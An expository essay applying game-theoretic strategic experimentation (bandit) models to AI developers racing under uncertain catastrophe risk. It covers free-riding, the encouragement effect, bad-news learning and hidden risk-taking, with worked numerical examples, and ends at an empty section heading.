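# How rivals in an AI race learn the risk of catastrophe: strategic experimentation models

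## Learning how dangerous a technology is by using it

Strategic experimentation models are game-theoretic models in which several players face the same technology without knowing at the start how good or how dangerous it is. They learn by using it or by watching what happens to others who use it. Economists have written such models with drug trials, oil exploration and aircraft batteries in mind, and the same structure fits a race to build advanced AI.

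Suppose two AI developers can each move to a new, more capable kind of system or stay with the systems they already understand. Neither is sure whether the new kind can cause a catastrophe, and each can see what happens to the other. If one goes ahead, the other learns from the result without taking the risk itself, though it learns less from a year without an accident than from an accident. So each has a reason to let the other go first, and both may grow bolder as months pass without an accident. Whether that boldness is justified depends on how much evidence each of those months provides.

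### One player, then several

The simplest model has one player and two options. Statisticians call it a two-armed bandit, after "one-armed bandit", a slang name for a slot machine. The safe arm has a known payoff. The risky arm's payoff is unknown, and the player can learn it only by pulling that arm. A player who cares just about today's payoff pulls the risky arm only while it looks better than the safe one. A player who looks ahead keeps pulling it somewhat longer, because what they learn can improve their later choices. They can stay with the risky arm if it turns out well and go back to the safe one if it doesn't. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Cripps, Keller and Rady, 2003) credits a 1974 paper by Rothschild with starting the economics literature on this kind of active learning.

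*Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) extended the bandit problem to many players. Each player has a copy of the same bandit and watches the others play. The risky arm yields a noisy stream of payoffs, so a little good or bad news arrives at every moment, and the mathematics is hard. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004), a revision of the 2003 paper, made the problem tractable and was published in *Econometrica* in 2005. In this model, a good risky arm pays lump sums at random times and a bad one never pays, so the first payment to any player shows all of them that the arm is good. The paper's examples are health authorities trying a new drug and oil companies exploring a virgin site.

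In this literature, "experimenting" means using the risky arm while its type is still unknown, whether or not the use is a deliberate test. A developer that releases a new system purely for the revenue is experimenting, and its rivals see the results.

That last fact is the information externality: one player's risk-taking changes what the others know. It makes information a public good, and public goods invite free-riding, which here means holding back from the risk in order to learn from a rival who takes it. Keller and colleagues give formulas that show how much this matters. Let p be the probability that the risky arm is the bad kind, so that a higher p is always more pessimistic (they define it the other way round). Write s for the yearly payoff of the safe arm, g for the average yearly payoff of a good risky arm, and μ for the discount rate divided by the arrival rate of payments. Then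 N players who cooperate should go on using the risky arm until p reaches

(μ + N)(g − s) / [(μ + N)(g − s) + μs].

Suppose the safe arm pays 1 a year, a good risky arm pays 10 about once in five years (so g = 2), and the discount rate is 10 percent a year, which makes μ equal to 0.5. A short-sighted player stops as soon as p passes 0.5. A lone player who looks ahead continues until p reaches 0.75. Two players who cooperate continue until 0.83, because each trial now informs both of them. Two self-interested players who follow the same strategy stop at 0.75, the same point as the lone player who looks ahead. They also get there more slowly, because as the outlook worsens each shifts effort to the safe arm and leaves the other to experiment.

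In these results, "too little" experimentation means less than would maximize the players' joint benefit. The models leave out effects on anyone else. If a catastrophe would fall mostly on people outside the race, some free-riding between developers might be welcome, even though it is "inefficient" in this sense.

Bolton and Harris also found a force that works in the opposite direction, the encouragement effect. A player may take more risk than a lone player would, because good results will draw in the others, who will then produce more information. Keller and colleagues point out that this happens only under two conditions. The pioneer's extra risk-taking must make others more likely to join later, and what they then learn must still be useful to the pioneer. In their own model the second condition fails, because only a payoff from the risky arm could bring the others back, and a pioneer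 who has received one has nothing left to learn. The stopping point is therefore 0.75 with two players, the same as with one.

Nearly all of this literature solves for Markov perfect equilibrium. A strategy is Markov if it depends only on the current state and not on how the players got there. An equilibrium is Markov perfect if every player uses a Markov strategy that is a best reply to the others from every possible state. When players start with the same belief and see all of each other's choices and results, they continue to share one belief, which serves as the state. Rivals with different starting beliefs need a different treatment. The restriction to Markov strategies keeps the mathematics manageable, but it rules out responses to a rival's past conduct. *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, a survey by Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016), reports that once players may condition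 on history, fully efficient equilibria exist whenever the news is bad news. Free-riding therefore results partly from the restriction to Markov strategies, at least among players who can reward and punish each other over time.

### What a rival's risk costs

In the pure learning models, a rival's choice affects a player only through the information it reveals. An AI race also has a payoff externality, meaning that one player's risk-taking changes what the others gain or lose. A developer that moves first may take its rival's customers, and a large enough disaster would hurt both, whoever caused it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that compete for commercial leadership while each bears only part of the hazard its own speed adds. It finds that restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than a rule that binds them all.

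The two externalities can give a developer conflicting incentives. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci show in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms may delay entry to free-ride on a rival's experimentation, or rush in to gain the advantage of being first. A payoff externality can also weaken the encouragement effect. In the learning models, a pioneer benefits when others join because they add information without reducing its payoff. A developer that expects to lose business when its rival joins has much less reason to encourage the rival to do so.

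### Good news and bad news

*Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) keeps the structure of the earlier models but replaces lucky payments, such as an oil strike, with costly accidents, such as a battery fire, which it calls breakdowns. In the paper's example, Airbus learned from Boeing's trouble. It went back to nickel–cadmium batteries for its A350 after lithium-ion batteries were suspected of causing fires in a series of incidents on Boeing's 787.

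Good-news and bad-news learning lead to different behaviour because players draw opposite conclusions when nothing happens. In good-news learning, a breakthrough reveals that the technology is good, so each period without one makes players more pessimistic, and they eventually give up. In bad-news learning, an accident reveals that the technology is dangerous. Each period without one makes players more confident, so they carry on until an accident happens. Cooperating players who start out optimistic enough to use the risky technology will use it forever unless an accident stops them.

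Bad news also restores the encouragement effect, even when a single accident proves that the technology is dangerous. Hörner and Skrzypacz explain this by asking how a player should respond to a rival who follows the rule that would be best for a lone player, namely to use the technology when p is below some cutoff belief and otherwise stay safe. When p is just below the cutoff, the rival is already taking the risk, so the best response is to stay safe and watch. When p is just above it, the rival stays safe, so nobody learns anything unless the player takes the risk. Doing so for a while is worthwhile because a short period without an accident will bring p below the cutoff, and the rival will then start using the technology. Such a period suggests that the technology is safe but doesn't prove it, so the player can still learn from the rival's later experience. As p rises, the best response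 therefore changes from risky to safe, back to risky, and then to safe again, whereas a lone player would switch only once, at the cutoff.

Catastrophe risk from AI is like the risk from the batteries: the harm itself, or a smaller accident with the same cause, would reveal the danger. A safe system just keeps running without failing, and no single event proves it safe. Nobody can use the lessons of a catastrophe bad enough to end the game, so the learning has to come from accidents that people survive. Developers can also learn from safety tests and research, which give them some evidence that does not depend on anything going wrong.

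### How far a quiet spell should move a belief

Keller and Rady assume that the technology is either dangerous for all players or safe for all of them. If it is dangerous, accidents arrive at a hazard rate of λ₁, meaning the chance of an accident per year of use. If it is safe, the hazard rate is λ₀, which is lower and may be zero. The players know both rates but not which one applies.

Let X be the total exposure so far: the years of use, added up over all the developers. A technology with hazard rate λ gets through that exposure without an accident with probability exp(−λX). Bayes' rule compares this probability for the two kinds of technology and adjusts the odds of danger, p / (1 − p), accordingly:

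odds after a quiet spell = odds before × exp(−(λ₁ − λ₀) × X).

Over a short interval dt, with K developers using the technology, the same rule becomes dp = −K(λ₁ − λ₀)p(1 − p)dt. Beliefs therefore change fastest when p is near one half and hardly at all when developers are nearly certain. The hazard rates matter only through their difference, so if safe and dangerous systems had accidents equally often, developers would learn nothing from a decade without accidents.

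An accident moves the belief in a single jump, from p to

λ₁p / (λ₁p + λ₀(1 − p)),

which amounts to multiplying the odds of danger by λ₁/λ₀. If λ₀ is zero the accident is conclusive and p goes straight to 1.

Suppose a safe technology never causes accidents, a dangerous one causes one every five years of use on average (λ₁ = 0.2), and both developers start at p = 0.5, so the odds of danger are 1. If one developer uses the technology for five years without an accident, the odds fall to exp(−1), or 0.37, and p falls to 0.27. If both use it for those five years without an accident, the total is ten years of use, the odds fall to exp(−2), and p falls to 0.12. The table also covers other lengths of time and a second case in which a safe technology causes an accident every twenty years of use on average (λ₀ = 0.05).

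| Quiet years | λ₀ = 0, one developer | λ₀ = 0, two developers | λ₀ = 0.05, one developer | λ₀ = 0.05, two developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

A developer that stayed out for those five years also ends at 0.27, so it free-rides on the developer that took the risk.

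In the second case, an accident no longer proves that the technology is dangerous. It raises p from 0.5 to 0.8, and about nine more years of use by one developer without another accident would bring p back to 0.5.

The players are reasoning correctly when they grow more confident. Before the five years begin, one developer's use of the technology has a 32 percent chance of causing an accident, which would raise p to 1, and a 68 percent chance of causing none, which would lower it to 0.27. The average of these two values, weighted by their chances, is still 0.5, so the players do not expect to become more optimistic on average. But they can reason correctly and still become more confident in a dangerous technology, because it has a 37 percent chance of getting through five years of use without an accident, and the players then finish less worried than they started.

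The numbers also depend heavily on λ₁, which the players are assumed to know. If λ₁ is 0.02, so that a dangerous technology has an accident once in fifty years on average, the same five years without an accident lower p only from 0.5 to about 0.48. A short clean record is very weak evidence of safety when catastrophes are rare, and a developer that takes λ₁ to be ten times higher than it is will greatly overestimate how much that record shows. I would put more weight on this than on any of the subtler strategic effects, since nobody has a good estimate of λ₁ for advanced AI.

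### Races in which the players know the hazard

Most formal models of AI races leave out this kind of learning. In the best known, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, and the team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI first. Disaster then follows with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's level of safety. Every team knows this rule, but teams may not know how capable they and their rivals are. Surprisingly, the paper finds that knowing this can increase the risk of disaster. Take two teams that regard a rival's success as no better than a disaster, with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2. The paper's formulas give a risk of zero when nobody knows any team's capability, one in three when each team knows only its own, and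 five in twelve when all capabilities are public.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the contest, so that the stronger state does not always win. This partly reverses the earlier result, making public knowledge of capabilities less dangerous than private knowledge except where a small lead almost guarantees victory. States compete less when they discover a wide gap between them, and cut corners on safety when they discover they are close. Here too, each state is uncertain about its rival, while the chance of disaster is a known function of how much the winner spent on safety.

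*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from remarks at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both favored a pause if every competitor paused too. In this model too, firms learn nothing about future risk from surviving a risky year. The hazard is "a known function of the firms' technology levels", so they already know the odds of disaster at each level, though not when it will strike.

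In a companion paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) name the bandit models of Bolton and Harris and of Keller and colleagues as the closest formal relatives of their own. The models share the mathematics of choosing a speed at every moment, but the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do not learn about danger. Two firms decide how fast to advance while safety research improves at a steady pace. When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting mutual restraint is not. At intermediate levels both are equilibria, and when the hazard is high only restraint is. Firms that did not know the hazard would not know which of these situations they were in, and each month without a catastrophe would give them more reason to think the hazard was low.

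## When each rival bears its own accidents

Keller and Rady's model of accidents has exact formulas when a single accident proves the technology dangerous. N players choose at every moment between a safe option that costs s a year and a risky technology that costs nothing unless it causes an accident. A harmless technology never does, while a dangerous one causes each user accidents at hazard rate λ₁, with an average cost of h per accident. Whoever has the accident pays for all of it, but everyone sees it and learns from it. Players also see how heavily the others are using the technology, an assumption that Bonatti and Hörner drop in their work on public accidents.

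A player can move a fraction of its operations to the risky technology, and its savings and its chance of an accident are proportional to that fraction.

Suppose two developers have a discount rate of 5 percent (r = 0.05), a safe option costs 1 a year, and each accident costs 10. A dangerous technology causes an accident once every five years of use on average (λ₁ = 0.2), so it costs 2 a year, twice as much as the safe option. A harmless technology costs nothing.

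### Who would start, and at what belief

A short-sighted player compares only this year's costs. The risky technology costs λ₁hp on average, so the myopic cutoff belief is s/(λ₁h), which is 0.50 here.

A lone player who looks ahead does better by planning to use the technology until the first accident and then to return to the safe option for good. To price that plan, it helps to turn every cost into a yearly equivalent, the constant yearly payment with the same discounted value. An accident that costs 10 is worth the same as paying rh, or 0.5, every year from then on. After an accident the player therefore pays the equivalent of 1.5 a year: 0.5 for the accident and 1 for the safe option. But the accident lies some way off, and discounting multiplies the 1.5 by λ₁/(r + λ₁), or 0.8, which gives 1.2. The player pays this only if the technology is dangerous, so the plan's expected cost is 1.2p.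 That is less than 1, the cost of staying safe, as long as p is below 0.83. In general,

lone-player cutoff = (r + λ₁)s / [(rh + s)λ₁].

Now let N players cooperate to keep their average cost down. The first accident comes N times as fast, but it warns all of them and only one has to pay for it. The same calculation gives

cooperative cutoff = (r + Nλ₁)s / [(rh + Ns)λ₁].

For two players, this is 0.90. They accept worse odds than a lone player because each takes half the risk to get the same warning.

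When accidents are conclusive, these cutoffs determine whether anyone starts, because a developer's estimate of the danger never rises gradually to a cutoff. If two cooperating developers begin with a 0.92 probability that the technology is dangerous, they never use it. An unused technology produces no evidence, so in this model their estimate is still 0.92 a century later, even if the technology was harmless all along.

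### Where free-riding bites

Keller and Rady prove that the game has exactly one symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium. In it, each player weighs the extra cost of using the risky technology now, c(p) = λ₁hp − s (2p − 1 in the example), against the benefit of what its own use will teach it. That benefit is a slightly better outlook if nothing happens, minus the loss if an accident happens. Each player counts only its own share of the benefit, whereas a cooperating pair would count it twice because both members learn.

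When p is low enough, this makes no difference. Even if all its rivals are taking the full risk, a player will match them as long as p is no higher than

(r + Nλ₁)s / ([rh + s + (N − 1)λ₁h]λ₁),

which is 0.64 for two players. Up to that point the equilibrium is the same as full cooperation. Above it, a player whose rival took the full risk would rather stay safe and watch. Both therefore cut back to the fraction of full use at which the other is indifferent between risk and safety:

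k(p) = [s − W(p)] / [(N − 1)c(p)].

Here W(p) is a player's expected cost in equilibrium. In this middle range it has the form

W(p) = rh + s − rs/λ₁ + (rs/λ₁)(1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/p] + C(1 − p),

with the constant C chosen so that W meets the cooperative cost at p = 0.64 (C is about −1.35 in the example). The fraction k reaches zero where W(p) = s. That equation has no neat solution, but a numerical one puts the point at about 0.86, and above it both developers stay safe.

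| Belief p | Share of full use, each rival | Cost to each of two cooperating players | Cost to each of two rivals | Cost to a lone player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 0.70 | 55% | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| 0.75 | 31% | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 15% | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 0.85 | 3% | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 0.88 | 0% | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Free-riding raises the rivals' costs above those of a cooperating pair by at most about 0.04, or 4 percent of the cost of the safe option. The rivals always do at least as well as a lone player.

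The damage is much larger when measured in time. Developers need a combined four years of accident-free use to bring p down from 0.80 to 0.64. A cooperating pair gets there in two years and a lone developer in four. Two rivals take almost six, because each uses so little of the technology while it waits for the other. From a starting belief of 0.85, the rivals need about nineteen years and the cooperating pair less than three. So in the middle range, two rivals who watch each other can learn more slowly than a lone developer.

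Adding rivals widens the gap. The next table keeps the other numbers fixed.

| Players | Full use up to | Some use up to | Cooperation would continue to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

With many rivals, a player learns so much from the others that its own contribution hardly matters to it. It then takes the full risk only when the technology offers the better expected payoff today, as a short-sighted player would. The cooperative cutoff rises towards 1, because a large group can spread the loss from one accident so widely that each member's share is very small.

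### Why rivals still go further than a lone player

When p is between 0.83 and 0.86, a lone developer would never start, but two rivals do, on a small scale, because of the encouragement effect. At p = 0.85, each puts less than 3 percent of its operations at risk and expects a short-run loss from doing so. Each accepts that loss because, if nothing goes wrong, p falls and its rival puts more at risk, 15 percent at p = 0.80 and 55 percent at p = 0.70, and it can learn from the rival's later use. Keller and Rady conclude that the aircraft makers would try the new battery earlier if they could learn from each other, even with no advantage in being first.

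In the breakthrough model, by contrast, equilibrium experimentation never goes past the lone-player cutoff. In its symmetric equilibrium, free-riding comes near the end, when players cut their effort so sharply that they never quite reach the cutoff. Players worried about accidents are most hesitant at the beginning, and if they get through that stage without an accident, they stop free-riding and both take the full risk.

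In the model, a race can start slowly and cautiously, with each developer leaving most of the testing to the other, and then become a rush without any change in anyone's attitude to danger. Caution in the first years would therefore be poor evidence that the same developers will be cautious later.

### When more public information hurts

Suppose both developers are at p = 0.75, and somebody offers to publish a free test result that will move them to either 0.65 or 0.85 with equal probability. A lone player would accept the offer, since it would avoid a bad bet at 0.85. Two rivals would refuse, because the result would raise their expected cost from 0.843 to 0.852, the average of their costs at 0.65 and 0.85.

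This is because the test shifts the rival's risk-taking to the situation where it is least useful to the first developer. At 0.65 the rival uses the technology almost fully, but the first developer is already fairly confident and gains little from watching. At 0.85 evidence from the rival would be worth much more, but the rival has nearly stopped using the technology. In Keller and Rady's terms, W curves upwards between 0.64 and 0.86, so players in that range prefer their current belief to a small gamble over beliefs.

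The loss in this example is only about 1 percent, and it depends on the news being weak. A test that settled the question would lower the expected cost at 0.75 from 0.84 to 0.75. Watching a rival use the technology also remains worthwhile, because an accident would raise p to 1. But a weak test can leave both developers worse off by making them less useful to each other, though a regulator who cared about outsiders might not mind that. I don't think this is a case against publishing safety tests.

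### Taking turns

Besides the symmetric equilibrium, Keller and Rady construct others in which, over the middle range of beliefs, one developer takes the full risk while the other stays safe, and they swap roles at agreed beliefs. In the example, this keeps the technology in use up to a belief of 0.89, nearly as far as cooperation would. When p is close to 0.64, the symmetric equilibrium has the lower average cost. At p = 0.80, taking turns has a slightly lower cost, at 0.90 per player against 0.91. But with conclusive breakthroughs, taking turns always gives a better average result than the symmetric equilibrium.

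The split between the players can be very uneven. Suppose players A and B both start at p = 0.87. In the most lopsided equilibrium, A first uses the technology alone until p falls to 0.85, which takes just under a year without an accident. B then uses it alone until p reaches 0.64, which takes more than five and a half accident-free years. After that, both use it. At the start, A's expected cost is 0.95 and B's is 1.00, exactly what it would be if B never used the technology.

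So the developer that goes first, when the odds are worst, ends up better off than the one that waits. B gets A's information for free, but then bears the risk of the long middle stretch itself. Free-riding helps a player only if someone else will still be taking the risk when the information becomes useful.

These results change little if a harmless technology also has occasional accidents, as long as it is still better on average than the safe option. Two or more rivals still start at beliefs where a lone player would not, and still stop short of the cooperative cutoff. The calculation is harder, because a player may now carry on after an accident and the cutoffs no longer have closed forms. Keller and Rady (2019), in *Undiscounted Bandit Games*, avoid this problem by assuming that players weigh the distant future as heavily as the present. The symmetric equilibrium then has a simple formula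 for a broad class of payoffs.

### A result in which watching a rival adds nothing

Rosenberg, Salomon and Vieille (2010) find in *On Games of Strategic Experimentation* that when a rival's news is bad news, the marginal value of being able to observe the rival is zero. Players quit at the same belief as they would alone. This seems to contradict the encouragement effect.

The model has two players, each working on a risky project such as a new drug. A good project succeeds after a random delay, and a bad one never does. Each player decides when to give up and cannot restart the project afterward. The projects may be related, so that if one is good, the other is either more likely or less likely to be good.

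A rival can then bring bad news in two ways. If players see each other's results and their projects are negatively related, a rival's success suggests that one's own project is a dud. If the projects are positively related but players see only whether a rival is still working, a rival who quits reveals that it has had no success.

A player who is about to quit gains from waiting one more day only if something might happen that day to make the player stay. The player's own success would do that. Bad news from the rival would only strengthen the case for quitting, so the choice is the same as it would be with no rival. The rival still affects how quickly beliefs change, and therefore when a player quits. When the rival's news is good, players in equilibrium can continue past the cutoff for a lone player.

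Neither case covers pure accident news of the kind in the battery example. In Rosenberg and colleagues' model, a player's own project produces only successes, so a player who sees none becomes more pessimistic and moves closer to quitting. When the only news is accidents, a player who sees none becomes more optimistic. A developer sitting out at p = 0.85 may well decide to enter after its rival goes a year without an accident, and nothing stops it from doing so. The ban on returning also matters, because an encouragement effect among accident-averse players depends on drawing in a player who is currently holding back.

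Their test does carry over. Information from a rival is valuable only if it could change what the player does next, and to the player's advantage. The information Developer B gets in the lopsided equilibrium fails that test, because B watches A for most of a year and is no better off than if it had ignored the technology.

### Rivals who can punish free-riding

The other challenge concerns the restriction to Markov strategies. Hörner, Klein and Rady (2019), in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, let players respond to the past and change course at frequent, regular intervals. In their best equilibria, everyone takes the risk until their belief reaches an agreed threshold, under the threat that if one player holds back sooner, the rest will too, cutting off the supply of information. They may return to the original plan after a random interval.

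How well the threat works depends on how information arrives:

- If payoffs include steady noise that is itself informative, as in the Bolton–Harris model, the threat removes free-riding entirely in the limit as players become able to react ever faster.
- If information comes only from occasional successes, and a single success proves the technology good, the threat removes part of the free-riding. It can keep everyone at full use right up to the lone-player cutoff, whereas players in the symmetric Markov equilibrium cut back before they get there. It cannot take them past that cutoff, because after a success everyone wants to use the technology whatever happened before, so nobody would carry out the punishment.
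- If successes are only suggestive, the answer depends on how much one success changes beliefs. Small changes allow full efficiency and larger ones allow part of it.

Hörner and colleagues give a five-player example in which threats move players part of the way to the efficient outcome. A lone player stops when the probability that the technology is bad reaches about 0.55, and so do players in the symmetric Markov equilibrium. In the best equilibrium with threats, players continue until it reaches 0.60, while the efficient stopping point is 0.73.

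None of these cases involves accident news, and the main theorem does not cover Keller and Rady's model. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* conjectures in its concluding comments that threats would restore full efficiency there as well. The numbers in the example make this plausible. Suppose that, near the cooperative cutoff of 0.90, one developer holds back and the other responds by stopping altogether. The first would not want to carry on alone, because p is above the lone-player cutoff of 0.83. An accident in the meantime would make it even less willing, and a brief quiet spell would leave p well above 0.83. Each developer therefore knows that all learning stops if it holds back, so it weighs the benefit of both developers' trials against the cost of its own, as a cooperating pair would. The threat is also effective at lower values of p. At p = 0.75, for example, being left alone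 would raise a developer's expected cost from 0.83 to 0.90.

The earlier survey by Hörner and Skrzypacz presents efficiency under bad news as an established result. The 2019 paper leaves it as a conjecture for the breakdowns model, which is the safer reading. Either way, the amounts of free-riding in the tables above assume that players do not punish each other. To prevent free-riding, each developer must be willing to punish the other and able to see quickly that the other has cut back.

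### What an AI race adds

In Keller and Rady's model, the safe option costs 1 a year whatever the rival does. A developer that waits loses no customers to the one that goes ahead, and nobody wins anything by being first. In a race with a prize for being first, waiting for a rival's results would be less attractive, so developers would free-ride less. The threat in Hörner and colleagues' equilibria, that a rival will stop if a developer holds back, would also be much weaker. A developer that wants to win has little to fear from its rival stopping, and might hold back to make that happen.

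The model also confines the harm to the developer that has the accident. That developer loses 10 and continues with the safe option, while its rival learns from the accident at no loss. Harm to the rival would change both developers' incentives. Harm to outsiders would leave their behavior the same but change what counts as too much risk. Suppose people outside the race also lose 10 in each accident. Putting the full loss of 20 into the cooperative formula lowers the right cutoff from 0.90 to 0.75. Two rivals would still use the technology up to 0.86, so they would take too much risk between 0.75 and 0.86, even while free-riding on each other. If outsiders lost 90, the right cutoff would be 0.32. The rivals would still take the full risk up to 0.64, twice that cutoff, and free-riding would only make them cut back between 0.64 and 0.86, when they should already have stopped.

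## When rivals cannot see each other's risk-taking

In Keller and Rady's model, each developer can see how heavily its rival is using the risky technology, but companies often can't see this. An AI developer may give a new system to its own staff, and outsiders may hear of it only if something goes wrong. Bonatti and Hörner (2016) change only the assumption about visibility in *Learning to Disagree in a Game of Experimentation*. Everyone still sees every accident, but nobody sees how much risk the others have been taking. One of their examples is tax evasion, which is private until somebody gets caught.

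When developers cannot see each other's risk-taking, then over a middle range of beliefs no equilibrium remains in which a developer follows a predictable plan. Developers who start with the same belief also come to disagree, even though they see the same accidents.

The numbers are the same as in the earlier accident example (r = 0.05, λ₁ = 0.2, s = 1 and h = 10), and both developers start at p = 0.75.

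### Why half measures fail

When rivals can watch each other, both use the technology partially in the middle range. When they can't, a developer does best to take no risk until some date and then take the full risk until an accident happens.

Suppose a developer wants one year's worth of its own experience within the next two years. It could run half its operations on the technology for two years, or stay safe for the first year and use the technology fully in the second. Both plans produce the same amount of evidence. But above p = 0.5 the technology costs more than the safe option on average, and the second plan postpones that loss. It also gives the rival more time to have an accident first, which would spare the developer the risk. With two players, the gain from postponing a small amount of risk is

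r(λ₁hp − s) + λ₁p(1 − ν)(λ₁h − s),

where ν is the probability that the rival is still playing safe, given that the technology is dangerous and nothing has gone wrong. Both terms are positive throughout the middle range in the example.

Partial use is also unstable. A developer that secretly uses the technology a little more than planned, and has no accident, becomes more confident and wants to use it even more. Its rival doesn't see this, so it doesn't react.

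### Why no pair of starting dates works

Each developer therefore chooses only a starting date. If A knew B's date, it could either start at once or let B go first and start after 2.6 years of accident-free use by B had lowered A's belief to 0.64. At that point A would take the full risk even with B doing the same. Waiting is better for A if B starts within about 10.3 years, and starting at once is better if B would take longer.

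Whatever pair of start dates the developers plan, at least one would prefer to change its own. If both plan the same date, each would rather start 2.6 years later, or at once if the date is very distant. Suppose A plans to start at once and B after 2.6 years. B would not change its date, but A could lower its expected cost from 0.865 to 0.845 by waiting 5.1 years. B would then prefer to wait 7.7 years. The developers keep moving their dates past each other's until one faces a rival that won't start for more than 10.3 years. That developer prefers to start at once, and the cycle repeats.

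Staggered starts work when use is visible. If B sees A sitting idle, B learns nothing and stays safe too, so A can't gain by delaying its turn. When use is hidden, B starts after 2.6 years because it believes A has run tests that A never ran. A can then free-ride on B, which is more confident than it should be.

### A starting date drawn at random

In equilibrium, each developer draws its starting date at random and keeps it secret. Bonatti and Hörner prove that this is the only equilibrium with two developers, and the only symmetric one with more. The probabilities must make each developer indifferent among all the dates it might draw.

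Write o(t) for the odds of danger in the eyes of a developer that has used nothing itself after t quiet years. Let L be the odds at the lone-player cutoff (5 in the example, since that cutoff is 0.83) and let μ be r/λ₁, or 0.25. For two players, Bonatti and Hörner's formulas simplify to

o(t) = L − (L − o(0)) × exp(rt)

chance that a developer is still waiting at t = [(1 + μ) × o(t) − μL] / o(0).

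With o(0) = 3, each developer starts immediately with probability 17 percent, later but before 9.4 years have passed with probability 50 percent, and at exactly 9.4 years with probability 33 percent. At that last date, a developer that has only watched reaches p = 0.64 and has no reason to wait longer.

The chance of an immediate start can't be zero. If neither developer ever started on the first day, neither would learn anything at first, and at p = 0.75 a developer with nothing to learn from its rival prefers to begin. The start date only has to be unpredictable to the rival, so a developer doesn't need to choose it at random.

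When use is hidden, neither rival starts at beliefs above p = 0.83, whereas two rivals who could see each other's use would start on a small scale at beliefs as high as 0.86. Hidden use removes the encouragement effect, because one rival can't draw the other in with a record the other can't see.

Extra rivals don't help either. With four developers instead of two, each one's chance of starting at once drops from 17 to 6 percent, and the last date moves out to 12.3 years. The expected cost per developer stays exactly the same, because the others delay enough to cancel the benefit of any information a newcomer could add.

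### Two developers after a quiet year

Suppose that A happened to draw the first day and B the last date. A year passes without an accident.

B sees no accident, which could mean that the technology is harmless or that A has not started using it. B had given A only a 21 percent chance of starting within the year, so the quiet year is weak evidence of safety, and B's belief falls from 0.75 to 0.74. A has the same weak evidence from B's quiet year, but it has also used the technology for a year without an accident, so its belief falls to 0.70. The last column of the table gives the belief both would hold if each knew exactly what the other had done.

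| Quiet years | A, which began at once | B, still waiting | Both, if they knew each other's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| 9.4 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.31 |

A is somewhat too confident, because it counts use by B that never took place. B is much too worried, because it doesn't know how much evidence A's record contains. Both started with the same beliefs, and neither made a mistake in reasoning.

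If A has used the technology for d years longer than B, A's odds of danger equal B's odds multiplied by exp(−λ₁d). When d is 9.4, B's odds are about six and a half times A's. This ratio stays constant once B starts, because both developers' odds then fall at the same rate. By then each knows that the other is using the technology, but not when the other started. The gap in p eventually shrinks, because both beliefs approach zero. An accident would close it at once by raising both to 1.

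The developers also disagree about whether the other has started. After five quiet years, A puts the chance that B has started at 34 percent, while B puts the chance that A has started at 30 percent. If the technology is dangerous, five quiet years are a sign that the rival is idle, and on that assumption each developer lowers its estimate from 40 percent to 26 percent. A harmless technology would stay quiet however many developers were using it, so the quiet would not be evidence about the rival. A's estimate is higher because A is more inclined than B to think the technology harmless.

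Bonatti and Hörner assume that a single accident is conclusive. They expect the disagreement to be worse when an accident is only suggestive, though they have not solved that case. If every developer stopped after a suggestive accident, they would get no more evidence and their beliefs would stay at different levels. The developers with the longest private records might then resume using the technology while the others stayed out.

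### Why visible use helps when the news is bad

Hidden use makes the developers worse off. The next table shows each developer's expected cost at p = 0.75, and how many years without an accident it would take for an outsider who sees only accidents to lower p to 0.64. When use is visible or cooperative, the developers share that outsider's belief.

| | Cost per developer | Quiet years until p = 0.64 |
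|---|---|---|
| Cooperating pair | 0.83 | 1.3 |
| Two rivals, visible use | 0.84 | 2.4 |
| Two rivals, hidden use | 0.88 | 5.8 |
| Lone developer | 0.90 | 2.6 |

Two rivals that cannot see each other's risk-taking learn more slowly than a lone developer. But each is slightly better off than it would be alone, because it may get a warning from the other's accident before having one itself.

Bonatti and Hörner attribute the benefit of visibility to the encouragement effect, in which a developer that sees a rival use the technology without an accident does more testing itself. This partly offsets free-riding. Hidden use removes that incentive. It also causes other losses, because developers start at different dates and can't tell how much evidence of safety the lack of accidents provides.

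With good news, rivals react the opposite way. When a developer sees its rival try the technology without success, it becomes more pessimistic and experiments less. In the good-news example from the start, with payments about once in five years, two developers whose efforts are hidden would both experiment at full intensity until p reached the lone-player cutoff of 0.75. From a starting belief of 0.5, that takes 2.7 years without a payment. If they can see each other's efforts, p approaches the cutoff but never reaches it. In that case, visibility delays experimentation without changing the total amount.

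When the news is bad, there are remedies besides full disclosure. Bonatti and Hörner show that a mediator, such as a trade association, can lower costs by privately advising each developer when to start, so long as the advised dates are somewhat correlated. They also find that an insurance scheme, in which the other developers partly compensate whoever has the accident, can restore the cooperative outcome whether or not developers can see each other's use of the technology. A subsidy for the risky technology would increase testing but leave the developers uncoordinated.

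### Visible use with private results

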